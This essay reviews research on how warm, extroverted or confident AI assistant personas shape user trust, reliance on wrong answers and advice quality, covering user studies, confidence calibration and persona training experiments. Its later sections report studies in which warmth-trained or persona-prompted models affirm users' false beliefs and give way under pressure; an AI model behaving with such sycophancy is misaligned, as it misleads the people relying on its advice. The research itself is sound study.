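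Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, came closer to cleanly separating warmth from extroversion. They showed illustrated stories with recorded speech to 140 Americans with an average age of 66. In the stories, a voice assistant called Robin reminds Arthur, an older man who lives alone, about chores, or warns him of emergencies, then explains why it spoke up. Each participant heard one of four versions of Robin: high or low in agreeableness (the trait closest to warmth), or high or low in extroversion.

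On rubbish day, the agreeable Robin said a reminder "might be helpful", while the disagreeable one told Arthur to take the rubbish out now. The extroverted Robin called it the "perfect time to get it done!", and the introverted one said it was Thursday morning. All four versions cited the same facts in the same synthetic voice. In a separate check, people could tell high from low agreeableness 97% of the time and high from low extroversion 88% of the time.

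| Rating | Effect of high agreeableness (*r*) | Effect of high extroversion (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Likeability | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| Trust | 0.33 | −0.01 |
| Intention to adopt | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Reliance (self-reported) | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Satisfaction with explanations | 0.30 | −0.09 |
| Intelligence | 0.05 | −0.08 |

The effect size *r* in the table compares a random person from the "high" group with a random person from the "low" group. It is the chance that the first gives the higher rating minus the chance that the second does. An *r* of 0.33 means that the agreeable Robin gets the higher trust rating in about two pairs out of three, ignoring ties. For extroversion, the two people are about equally likely to give the higher rating. All the agreeableness effects except the one on intelligence were statistically significant after correction, and none of the extroversion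 effects were.

With 35 people in each group, the estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for extroversion's effect on trust runs from −0.29 to 0.26, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. For agreeableness, it runs from 0.07 to 0.57. Mathur and colleagues did not test whether the two traits differ in their effect on trust. Judging from the intervals, the two effects differ by about 1.8 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence for an effect is stronger for agreeableness, but the study does not prove that it matters more than extroversion.

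A bigger problem is that the study had no neutral Robin. Participants called the disagreeable version "rude", "condescending" and "snarky", so the gap in trust may mostly show that rudeness lowered trust. Few companies want to launch a rude adviser. Rahman and Desai found that several popular models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already scored near the top of the scale for agreeableness without any instructions. Companies are therefore choosing between a friendly chatbot and an even friendlier one, which probably affects trust less than the choice between a kind chatbot and a rude one.

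Agreeableness made Robin seem more empathetic but no more intelligent. Extroversion had a similar effect for the financial adviser. Mathur and colleagues could rule out only a fairly large effect on perceived intelligence, partly because participants gave the top mark on about half of the items, which left little room for higher scores. Still, both studies suggest that an engaging manner affects people's comfort with an assistant more than their opinion of its knowledge.

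Extroversion did change how the type of evidence affected trust. Robin justified itself sometimes with what Arthur had told it before and sometimes with readings from sensors in the home. Trust in the introverted Robin was 0.31 points higher on a five-point scale when it cited sensors than when it cited earlier conversations. For the extroverted Robin, the difference was −0.03. The gap between these two differences was significant (p < 0.001 after correction), and there was a similar gap in people's intention to adopt the assistant.

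Mathur and colleagues suggest that short, factual sentences may have let the sensor data stand out as direct evidence. If so, a lively style could make people less sensitive to what advice is based on, which would be a serious fault in an adviser. But the experiment does not establish this, because the sensors were always right and a remembered conversation is often a good reason for a reminder. To test it, researchers would have to make some of the sensor readings wrong and see whether people who heard the extroverted Robin lost trust more slowly.

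### A confident coding agent

Experts may react differently, since they can check an assistant's work. In *Personality-Driven AI Agents* (Garg, M and DeLaPena, 2026), an exploratory study at Amazon, 14 professional software developers tidied up code with three versions of an AI agent. One had no added personality, "Cautious Guardian" was highly conscientious, reserved and rather anxious, and "Decision Builder" was outgoing, open to new ideas and calm. The agent completed the task and passed the tests in all 42 sessions, so no version was worse by that standard.

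Half of the 14 developers liked Decision Builder best, and only three preferred Cautious Guardian. Yet on average they trusted Cautious Guardian slightly more, rating it 3.93 out of 5, against 3.36 for Decision Builder and 3.43 for the plain version. With so few people, these differences could easily be chance (p = 0.274). Trust in Decision Builder also varied far more from person to person (standard deviation 1.28, against 0.73 for Cautious Guardian). Four developers saw Decision Builder's confidence as reckless and stopped trusting it, while three found Cautious Guardian's checks excessive.

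As in the financial experiment, people's favourite was not the version they thought most reliable. However, the study provides little evidence about extroversion itself. It measured perceived extroversion by how proactive an agent seemed, and the developers did not rate Decision Builder as noticeably more proactive. They did notice that Cautious Guardian warned them about more risks and that Decision Builder explored more options. Garg and colleagues also counted the agents' questions as a sign of extroversion, but the reserved Cautious Guardian asked roughly twice as many as Decision Builder. The confident wording and the scarcity of warnings probably divided the developers, and an agent could have both without being sociable.

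### Warm wording and wrong answers

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) directly measured whether people accept what a chatbot tells them, which trust ratings do not show. In the study, 199 people answered six tricky multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question. Half of its answers were right and half were wrong. For the mirror question, the right answer was bottlenose dolphins and the wrong one was Asian elephants. Participants could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

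Some participants used a neutral chatbot and others a warm one. The warm chatbot's answers were rewrites of the neutral chatbot's, so the content stayed the same. Each rewrite began with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. The warm chatbot's initial answers were therefore exactly as accurate as the neutral one's, which is an advantage over the financial experiment. But this design can't show whether making a model warmer also makes it less accurate.

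Warmth made people more likely to choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong. It raised the log-odds of agreement by 0.72 (standard error 0.33, p = 0.030), which roughly doubles the odds. For a participant with average scores facing a typical question, this would raise the chance of accepting the wrong answer from about 35% to about 53%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from a 1.1-fold to a 3.9-fold increase in the odds.

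Yazan and colleagues argue that warmth matters especially when the chatbot is wrong, because users then find conflicting information and feel unsure. Their results give this little support. Warmth raised the log-odds of agreement almost as much when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, by 0.66, and this effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). A simpler explanation is that warmth made people somewhat more willing to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong, which would increase overreliance and reduce underreliance.

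It would also explain why warmth had no significant effect on accuracy. Users who agree with an adviser indiscriminately become more accurate only if the adviser is right more often than they are, and this chatbot was right half of the time.

The result on wrong answers is fragile. The researchers tested warmth's effect on agreement three times (for wrong answers, right answers and all answers together), and a simple correction for three tests would require a p-value below about 0.017. But the analysis may also understate the effect, because it controls for people's general trust in chatbots, which participants reported only after the experiment. If the warm chatbot had already raised that trust, controlling for it would have removed part of warmth's effect from the estimate.

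Warmth did not detectably change whether people checked the answers. Checking depended mostly on the person, with 82 participants opening ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. The estimates of warmth's effect are very imprecise, though, so it may still have made a difference.

When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth, three as a reason to trust it and four as a reason not to. The researchers infer that warmth affects trust subconsciously. They may be right, but people giving a brief explanation often leave out things they are aware of.

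### Why the findings differ

Friendliness is more likely than extroversion to raise trust, judging by the one study that varied them separately. Its effect is probably moderate. On a rough conversion to a common scale, trust differed by about 0.6 standard deviations between the kind and rude versions of Robin, and agreement differed by about 0.4 standard deviations between the warm and neutral question-answering chatbots. Given the uncertainty, either effect could be close to zero. The warm chatbot also used emojis and exclamation marks, as extroverted chatbots do, so some of its effect may come from liveliness. Yazan and colleagues cite the extroverted financial adviser as evidence about warmth.

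The studies also compared very different amounts of friendliness. Robin was either kind or rude. People rated even the "neutral" question-answering chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.78 out of 7, and the warm version at 5.66. The travel chatbot's high version went further than many users wanted. All three results would fit a pattern in which trust rises as a chatbot goes from rude to civil, rises less from civil to warm, and perhaps falls when it becomes gushing. Nobody has yet tested that whole range with a single trait.

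The task matters as well. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people used sliders to adjust a chatbot's personality while they discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare or a difficult team. They wanted different personalities for different conversations, but they always wanted the chatbot to be engaging, helpful and decent. Mathur and colleagues cite an experiment by Gómez and colleagues on medical decisions at home, in which an empathetic style made no significant difference to whether people accepted an explanation. They also cite Shahid and colleagues, who found that older adults preferred different personalities in a short laboratory session than over longer use at home, so people who like a cheerful manner at first may tire of it.

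So an engaging persona can raise trust, but "extroversion" doesn't describe the cause well. In the financial experiment, the adviser's friendliness or its infrequent use of uncertain words may have raised trust more than its liveliness did.

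## Expressed confidence and how people read it

Advisers who avoid words like "maybe" may win trust because people often assume that someone who sounds sure knows more and is right more often. Psychologists call this rule of thumb the confidence heuristic.

How far an adviser's confidence misleads listeners depends on her calibration. Suppose she says she is 95% sure of each of 100 recommendations, and 70 are right. She is overconfident by 25 percentage points. If she had said 70% each time, she would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing anything more about the subject. Calibration alone does not make an adviser useful, though. Someone who says "50%" every time and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but listeners can't tell which of her recommendations are good. For that, they need an adviser who sounds surer when she is right than when she is wrong.

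A client who consults an adviser only a few times learns little about her calibration. The overconfident adviser, who is right 70% of the time, has a 17% chance of getting five recommendations in a row right (0.7⁵), and a client who saw only those five might even think her underconfident.

### The appeal of an overconfident adviser

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various shares would rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, two-thirds would rather hire him. The two advisers were right equally often, but students judged the overconfident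 one to be more knowledgeable. In the third experiment, his confidence also affected how many correct predictions they thought he had made.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, report that the two advisers agreed on whether each share would rise or fall and were right about 18 of the 24. The overconfident adviser stated about 15 percentage points more confidence, saying 80% where the other said 65%. A client who bought every share the adviser expected to rise would therefore have bought the same shares with either one.

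The extra confidence would matter when the client decides how much to invest. Under the Kelly rule, a standard formula for repeated bets, a client betting at even odds would stake 30% of their money when the chance of winning is 65%, but 60% when it is 80%. Price and Stone showed that overconfidence attracts clients, but did not measure how much it costs those clients.

The students may also have had a better reason for their preference than a crude rule of thumb. When a share rises, a forecast that gave it an 80% chance of rising looks more accurate than one that gave it 65%, so anyone who judged the forecasts one at a time would have seen the overconfident adviser do better in 18 of 24 cases.

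Confident people have a similar advantage in groups. *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?* (Anderson and Kilduff, 2009) attributes the influence of dominant people to behaviour that makes them seem competent. Management-Issues' *Survival of the loudest* quotes Anderson as saying that the most dominant quarter of participants gave answers 63% of the time and the least dominant quarter 36%, although the two groups were equally competent. This is relevant to extroverted chatbots because "assertive" is one of the adjectives designers use to create them. But the dominant people stood out partly by speaking up more than others. A chatbot answers every question anyway and usually has no rivals in the conversation, so only its wording can make it seem dominant.

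Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite research suggesting that some human advisers knowingly overstate their confidence because they expect to benefit, and that people are more likely to choose advisers who give more precise estimates.

### When a sure tone is good evidence

It is reasonable to rely on an adviser's confidence if it varies with the adviser's accuracy. Suppose an adviser is right 60% of the time, and sounds sure in 80% of her right answers and 30% of her wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 60 are right, and she sounds sure in 48 of those. Of the 40 wrong answers, she sounds sure in 12. So when she sounds sure, the probability that she is right is

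P(right | sure) = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8

She sounds hesitant in the other 40 answers, and only 12 of those (30%) are right. A listener can therefore learn a good deal from her tone about whether an answer is right.

If a persona makes her sound equally sure of every answer, a sure answer is right only 60% of the time, but a listener used to her old manner still expects it to be right 80% of the time. A less extreme persona can cause the same problem. If she sounds sure in 95% of her right answers and 85% of her wrong ones, a sure answer is right about 63% of the time.

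The cost depends on how well the listener would do alone. Assume that listeners follow an answer only if they think it more likely to be right than their own, and that their own accuracy doesn't depend on how sure the adviser sounds. They then make the right decision this often:

| Adviser's tone | Listener who is right 70% of the time alone | Listener who is right 40% of the time alone |
|---|---|---|
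| Varies with accuracy | 76% | 64% |
| Always sure | 60% | 60% |
| Always hesitant | 70% | 40% |

The more knowledgeable listener does 16 percentage points worse with the always-sure persona and would have done better alone. The recommendations are the same as before, so a persona can lead people to worse decisions without changing the substance of the advice. The four-premise argument doesn't cover this possibility unless honest confidence counts as part of the quality of advice.

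The less knowledgeable listener loses only 4 points with the always-sure persona but 24 with the always-hesitant one. Inexpert users may therefore have more to fear from an adviser that hedges everything than from one that always sounds sure. However, the table covers only whether decisions were right or wrong, and someone who is too sure of a share may also put too much money into it.

### What happens when people see the errors

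Sah and colleagues contrast the confidence heuristic with the calibration hypothesis, which Tenney and colleagues had tested with fictional eyewitnesses. According to this hypothesis, people assume a confident source is reliable until they see evidence to the contrary, and then they punish a confident error more than a hesitant one.

In Sah and colleagues' first experiment, 184 people, most of them students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant then heard the estimate of a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser was either about 95% sure or about 30% sure, and was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them. Participants learned the true weight after each of these five.

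Participants rated the accurate adviser as more credible when he was confident (4.00 out of 5) than when he was not (3.67). They rated the inaccurate adviser as less credible when he was confident (2.23) than when he was not (2.84). The adviser's accuracy affected how far participants moved towards his advice, but his confidence made no significant difference.

The second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser had been. Some learned this for free after each photograph and some never did. Others could pay for it with one of the lottery tickets they were earning towards a $100 prize. Sah and colleagues measured the adviser's influence as

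influence = |final guess − first guess| / |advice − first guess|

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 180 and settles on 174 has moved 24 of the 30 pounds towards the advice, so the influence is 0.8.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of hesitant advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available at a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |

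The difference was statistically significant only when participants got no feedback or had to pay for it. Without feedback, they rated accurate and inaccurate advisers as equally accurate. When they had to pay for feedback, they bought it for an average of 0.63 of the five photographs if the adviser was confident and 1.58 if he was hesitant. Participants therefore checked confident advisers less, whether or not those advisers were accurate.

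Advisers' confidence affected people's behaviour more clearly than their ratings of the adviser. Without feedback, confident advisers scored only 0.34 points higher for credibility. When participants could get feedback only by giving up a ticket, they did not rate confident advisers as significantly more credible, even though they moved further towards their advice. So although participants in the financial experiment did not place more trust in the more assertive adviser's competence, its assertiveness may still have influenced their choices.

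The evidence that overconfidence backfires comes from an extreme case, since few real advisers claim to be 95% sure and are then wrong five times in a row. Price and Stone's students also saw how the shares had done but still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest that 15 extra points may have been too few to notice, and that the students, who apparently earned nothing for accuracy, may not have paid close attention. People may therefore still prefer a moderately overconfident adviser after some feedback.

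Some people distrust high confidence from the start. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. People who did poorly saw high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to see it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident advisers more expert, unless the situation gave good reason to be certain. Advisers also seemed more expert when their confidence varied between predictions, even if it was lower on average. This is sensible, because confidence that never varies doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

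But in Price and Stone's third experiment, students who enjoyed effortful thinking seemed to like the overconfident adviser more. Enjoying effortful thinking is different from checking one's first impression, so both findings may be true.

### Confidence labels on AI advice

An AI system can express confidence through its tone, or through a number or label attached to each answer. Somebody can check a number such as "80%" against the system's record, but a cheerful "This one's a winner!" is much harder to check, and the system's persona may produce such remarks whatever the answer is.

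In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each suggestion had a label describing the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident. On eight puzzles the labels were well calibrated, with high confidence in right suggestions and low confidence in wrong ones. On seven the labels were reversed, and on the other five they showed moderate confidence. After people saw the suggestions, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with well-calibrated labels and by only 2 points on those with reversed labels.

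The researchers suggest that people may have sensed when the labels were misleading, because they rated suggestions with well-calibrated labels slightly more useful (2.21 on a four-point scale, against 2.09). The confidence level on the label made a much bigger difference to the ratings, which averaged 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low. A simpler explanation of the accuracy results is that people mostly followed confident suggestions and ignored hesitant ones, which works only if the labels are right.

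The researchers' index of how often people rejected correct advice supports this explanation. A value of 1 means that people with a wrong first answer rejected correct suggestions as often as they accepted them. The index was 5.96 for suggestions with low confidence and 0.53 for those with high confidence. People relied on the confidence labels even though the labels were almost useless over the whole session, helping on eight puzzles and misleading on seven.

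Accuracy still rose slightly with misleading labels. People in an earlier pilot had solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so there were few right answers for a confident mistake to spoil. The labels did harm mainly by leading people to ignore correct suggestions labelled with low confidence. People who know more about a task could be harmed more by a confident mistake. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so a difference in difficulty between the two sets may have affected the result.

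Warning people that an AI's confidence is misleading does not necessarily improve their decisions. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants who learned that an AI was badly calibrated trusted it less and rejected more of its correct advice, so their decisions were no better overall. Such a warning gives people a reason to doubt the AI but does not help them identify which of its answers are unreliable.

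### Tone and the effect of hedging

A persona mostly expresses confidence through tone. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans to rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI's response. The researchers wrote each response in three tones: hedged (with phrases like "I'm not sure"), plain, and emphatic (with words like "undoubtedly"), and also varied the amount of detail.

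People moved an average of 15.6 points towards the AI's position after a plain response, 13.2 after an emphatic one and 10.6 after a hedged one. Plain responses also made people change sides more often than hedged ones did, but the difference between emphatic and hedged responses was not significant. The researchers did not compare the plain and emphatic tones directly, so it is less certain that emphatic responses persuade less than plain ones. They had expected influence to increase with confidence, and the results only partly supported this.

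This result applies fairly directly to personas. Leaving out hedges mattered most, and the extroverted financial adviser tended to leave them out. A chatbot can therefore be persuasive without boasting. Wu and colleagues also noticed that their model left out hedges by default, so even an adviser with no special persona may sound surer than it should.

The AI was always right in the fact-checking task, so the study can't show whether a confident tone makes people accept wrong facts. Hedging in that task could only discourage people from believing something true. Across both tasks, people moved away from the AI's position after about 23% of hedged responses, compared with about 17.5% of plain or emphatic ones. Some of the people who moved away had misread which side the AI was on.

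According to Wu and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's overreliance on incorrect AI suggestions. Zhou and colleagues found that people were more likely to check an AI's answer when it expressed uncertainty, much as Sah's participants bought more feedback on hesitant advisers. Together with Wu's results, these findings suggest that hedging reduces people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. Hedging therefore helps most if the system does it mainly when it is likely to be wrong. A persona that adds "I'm not sure" to everything would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

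### Confidence that people attribute to AI

People also judge how confident an AI is when it hasn't stated its confidence. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments. In the first, 113 people watched another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern, and rated how confident each seemed. The same rules generated both agents' choices and response times, but participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 and the person's at 46. The gap was about the same when the researchers replaced the robot with a "computer algorithm". It was smaller for a quiz about countries' populations (63 against 59) and disappeared overall when the task was to identify the emotion on a face.

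The last experiment tested whether the difference comes from what people expect of machines. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The two then performed equally well, but people still rated the one that had been more accurate as more confident, by about 4 points.

In another experiment, 52 people could revise their choices after receiving advice. When the advice contradicted their first choice, the odds of their changing it were nearly four times as high if they thought the advice came from an algorithm rather than a person. Colombatto and Fleming did not ask about confidence in that experiment, so people may have believed that the algorithm was more accurate. The agents were also very simple and never spoke. A chatbot's wording could easily matter more than people's assumptions about machines.

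Still, a company that makes its adviser sound surer may be adding to the confidence that users already assume it has, at least on questions with a factual answer. Choosing shares depends partly on facts, such as whether Amazon's profits rose last year. It also takes some judgement to decide whether the shares suit a cautious client, and people may rate an AI's judgement less highly.

Participants in these experiments also took faster responses as a sign of confidence. That makes some sense with people, who tend to answer faster when they are sure, but a chatbot may reply quickly only because its servers are not busy.

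### What a persona does to the signal

Adding a numerical confidence score doesn't fully solve the problem. If separate software calculates the score, the persona need not affect it, but if the language model writes the number itself, the persona may change that too. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, by Xu, Wen and colleagues, found that three models' stated confidence varied in stereotyped ways when they answered as, for example, an expert, a layperson, or someone of a particular race, gender or age. When a model playing a bold adviser states "90%", the number may therefore reflect the persona's boldness as much as the model's knowledge.

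The experiments with human advisers are useful here mainly because they varied the feedback participants received. A client who asks a chatbot about a pension may wait decades to learn whether the advice was good, which is closer to Sah's no-feedback condition than to the immediate-feedback one. Without feedback, confident advisers had about 50% more influence than hesitant ones. But their advice was only a number and a percentage expressing their confidence. A conversation also gives people reasons to weigh, which might make the adviser's confidence matter less.

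It is also unclear whether an extroverted persona removes the link between tone and accuracy or only makes the adviser sound surer overall. Takayanagi and colleagues did not examine whether the adviser still hedged where its advice was weakest. If it did, an attentive user could still use the hedges to spot weak advice. Researchers could test this by comparing two equally extroverted advisers, one that hedges only when its analysis is weak and one that never hedges.

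## How a persona changes the content of advice

Besides making an adviser sound surer, a persona may change what it recommends.

A user might write, "My emergency savings earn 2% and prices are rising by 4%, so I'm moving all of it into shares. Smart, right?" This plan is risky because shares may have fallen by a third when the user loses their job. A cheerful chatbot may mention only the good news, that shares have usually beaten inflation. A chatbot told to be careless may overlook the word "emergency". A friendly one may agree that the plan is smart, because friendly people in its training text often avoid contradicting each other. A confident one may shorten "shares have usually beaten inflation over ten years or more" to "shares beat inflation", leaving out the qualifications this user most needs.

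Any of these could explain why the extroverted financial adviser tended not to mention a share's drawbacks. Takayanagi and colleagues also gave the conscientious adviser high neuroticism, and an anxious persona probably mentions more risks whether or not it is diligent. Testing models on questions with known answers can distinguish between some of these explanations.

### Training models to be warmer

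In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to reply more warmly. For the training data, they took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer tone while keeping the meaning and the facts.

The original and warm versions answered the same questions in their own words: 500 general knowledge questions, 500 that invite common misconceptions, 500 medical exam questions rephrased as everyday queries about a relative, and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge.

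The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 percentage points, but the paper estimates an average of 7.43 points for questions without added context. The larger figures probably describe particular models under harder conditions. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote "up to 30% less accurate", which changes percentage points to per cent.

The researchers created harder conditions by adding a remark about the user's feelings, a wrong belief (such as "I think the answer is London" in a question about the capital of France), or both.

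| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Overall, warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. This sycophancy is a danger in an adviser because people often ask for advice with a plan already in mind. But warm models also made about 7 points more errors when the user had expressed no opinion, so sycophancy doesn't explain roughly two-thirds of the 11-point gap. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study (2026), a user asks only whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, while a warm one might reply that coughing is "an interesting response".

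Training a model on new text can make it less accurate whatever the text's tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether retraining alone explained the warm models' errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. This suggests that retraining alone did not cause the warm models' additional errors.

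The warm replies were shorter (734 characters on average, against 877), but the effect shrank only slightly, to 6.99 points, when the researchers adjusted for length. The warm models generally kept their knowledge and skill, scoring about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, though Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold control does not isolate friendliness perfectly, because warm and cold replies may differ in other ways. For example, cold replies were concise, which might help. The study also has limited bearing on extroversion. Its definition of warmth includes sociability, and the warm replies were informal, but the researchers did not train a model to be energetic or bold. Most companies set a persona with an instruction rather than training, and instructions had weaker and less consistent effects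 when the researchers tried them on three models. When questions contained wrong beliefs, the worst case, an instruction to be warm made Qwen-32b do 14 points worse and Llama-70b 12 points worse.

### Warmth or retraining?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the study lacked the most natural control, a model trained on the original replies with their tone unchanged. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters this way, using 15,870 conversations from the same source, and compared the results with those from training on warm rewrites.

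Accuracy fell by 6.3 points after training on the original replies and by 5.9 after training on the warm ones, averaged over the three models and the sets of general knowledge, misconception and medical questions that both teams used. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between long chats and short factual questions caused most of the decline.

This objection is strong for small models because the cold control covered only Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, so it cannot show what retraining alone does to a model the size of the one in the financial experiment. The objection is weaker for the larger models because their cold versions learned from the same conversations and stayed accurate, which a mismatch in the conversations cannot explain.

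The studies also used different tests. Ibrahim's models wrote replies to a person, while Shi and colleagues presented the medical and misconception questions as multiple choice, where a model only has to pick an option and its manner can have little effect on the answer.

Another of Shi's experiments suggests that this difference matters. The same three models were trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, with warm replies throughout. Accuracy on the three shared question sets now changed by no more than 3 points in any model. But scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model's answers under pressure contradict the beliefs it expresses without pressure. All three models scored higher on honesty when trained to suit their tone to the subject than when trained to be uniformly warm. The test has only 125 questions, so the individual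 figures are rough. Still, they fit Ibrahim's finding that warm models kept their general knowledge but gave worse answers in conversation.

### Extroverted and careless personas

*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* provides the most direct evidence on extroversion. It tested models by putting lists of trait adjectives before the questions. An instruction to be extremely extroverted lowered scores on the misconception questions by 4.6 points for GPT-4.1, 6.8 for a Llama 4 model and 9.4 for a Llama 3 model. General knowledge scores hardly changed.

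A long instruction can distract a model, whatever its content. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that even telling a model to be an expert lowers its factual accuracy on a standard knowledge exam, and that longer descriptions lower it more. But distraction cannot easily explain the result for GPT-4.1, because a persona with every trait set to the middle raised that model's score by 3.9 points.

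However, the persona instruction was very strong. It used "extremely" with every adjective and raised GPT-4.1's rating of its own narcissism from 3.1 to the top of a five-point scale. The model may have been playing a braggart. A milder persona might reduce accuracy much less, or not at all.

Low conscientiousness did far more damage. The models' scores fell by 20 to 40 points on tests of ethics and truthfulness, and fell substantially on general knowledge. But the instruction describes the speaker as "extremely negligent" and "extremely careless", so a model that answers carelessly is following it. When the team varied the wording of the instructions, models with low conscientiousness also gave way to a user's challenge 76% of the time, against 29% for models with high conscientiousness. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that declines in conscientiousness hurt structured analytical tasks most, such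 as the logic puzzles in American law school admission tests, which are closer than a quiz is to ranking four shares for a client.

Extroversion may also make a model somewhat less careful. In *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), researchers shifted a model's internal activity towards extroversion directly, instead of prompting it with personality adjectives. Its score for expressive skill rose from 0.45 to 0.52, while its scores for managing details and following rules fell moderately.

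In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) strengthened or suppressed the artificial neurons they associated with each personality trait. Models did about 10 points better on average with high extroversion than with low. By contrast, *BIG5-CHAT* had found that models trained to be less extroverted generally reasoned better.

Chen's result may reflect the method more than extroversion. All ten of the team's personas, high and low, made models worse on one set of reasoning problems and better at following instructions. Low extroversion lowered scores on the reasoning problems by 39.5 points, which looks more like damage to the model than an effect of shyness. Suppressing an equal number of unrelated neurons would show how much of the drop came from damage. The effects on reasoning also nearly disappeared in the largest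 model the team tested, which had 14 billion parameters.

*More Than Just Style* (2026) comes closest to a null result. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained four small models towards "thinking" or "feeling", which the Myers-Briggs personality test uses to contrast logic with personal values. Accuracy on standard tests changed by less than 1.2 points in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Yet in three of the four models, the thinking version chose safer lotteries more often than the feeling version did. When recommending films, one model's feeling version asked for more information in 74.8% of its replies, and its thinking version in only 5.9%. An adviser that rarely asks questions will struggle to find out what its client needs, and one that takes more risks may recommend different shares. A company that checks its persona only against standard tests could miss the changes that matter most for advice.

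### Do friendly personas agree more?

Friendliness is most likely to make advice worse through sycophancy, but a friendly persona does not always make a model more sycophantic. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave 13 small models 275 characters to play, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and presented each with 4,950 opinions to agree or disagree with. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed with the user more. The correlation was strongest, at 0.87, in Llama 3.1 8B, the model used for the financial advisers.

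The same nine models, however, agreed less when playing the average character than when playing none. Llama 3.1 8B's average agreement score was 0.36 out of 1 without a persona and 0.05 with one. Adding a persona to such a model might therefore reduce sycophancy, though a kinder persona would reduce it less than a harsh one. Software classified the replies partly by keywords. The prompts asked about opinions, many of them with no right answer, so the study measured how readily models agree rather than how often they endorse mistakes.

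*FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations and found that they were still often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model. In seven of the eight, it also made them fail more often to validate users who deserved it, and about half of these new failures were severe. Such failures matter because users with sound plans need to hear that their plans are sound. *FIGS* did not test personas, but it shows that a short instruction about priorities can still change what the strongest models tell people.

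### How ratings favour a style

Companies may end up with such personas without choosing them. Developers commonly train models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and those judgements depend on style as well as accuracy. In 2024 Hosking and colleagues found that people judged assertive answers to be more accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may similarly reward warmth over correctness, which would train models to avoid disagreement when the two conflict.

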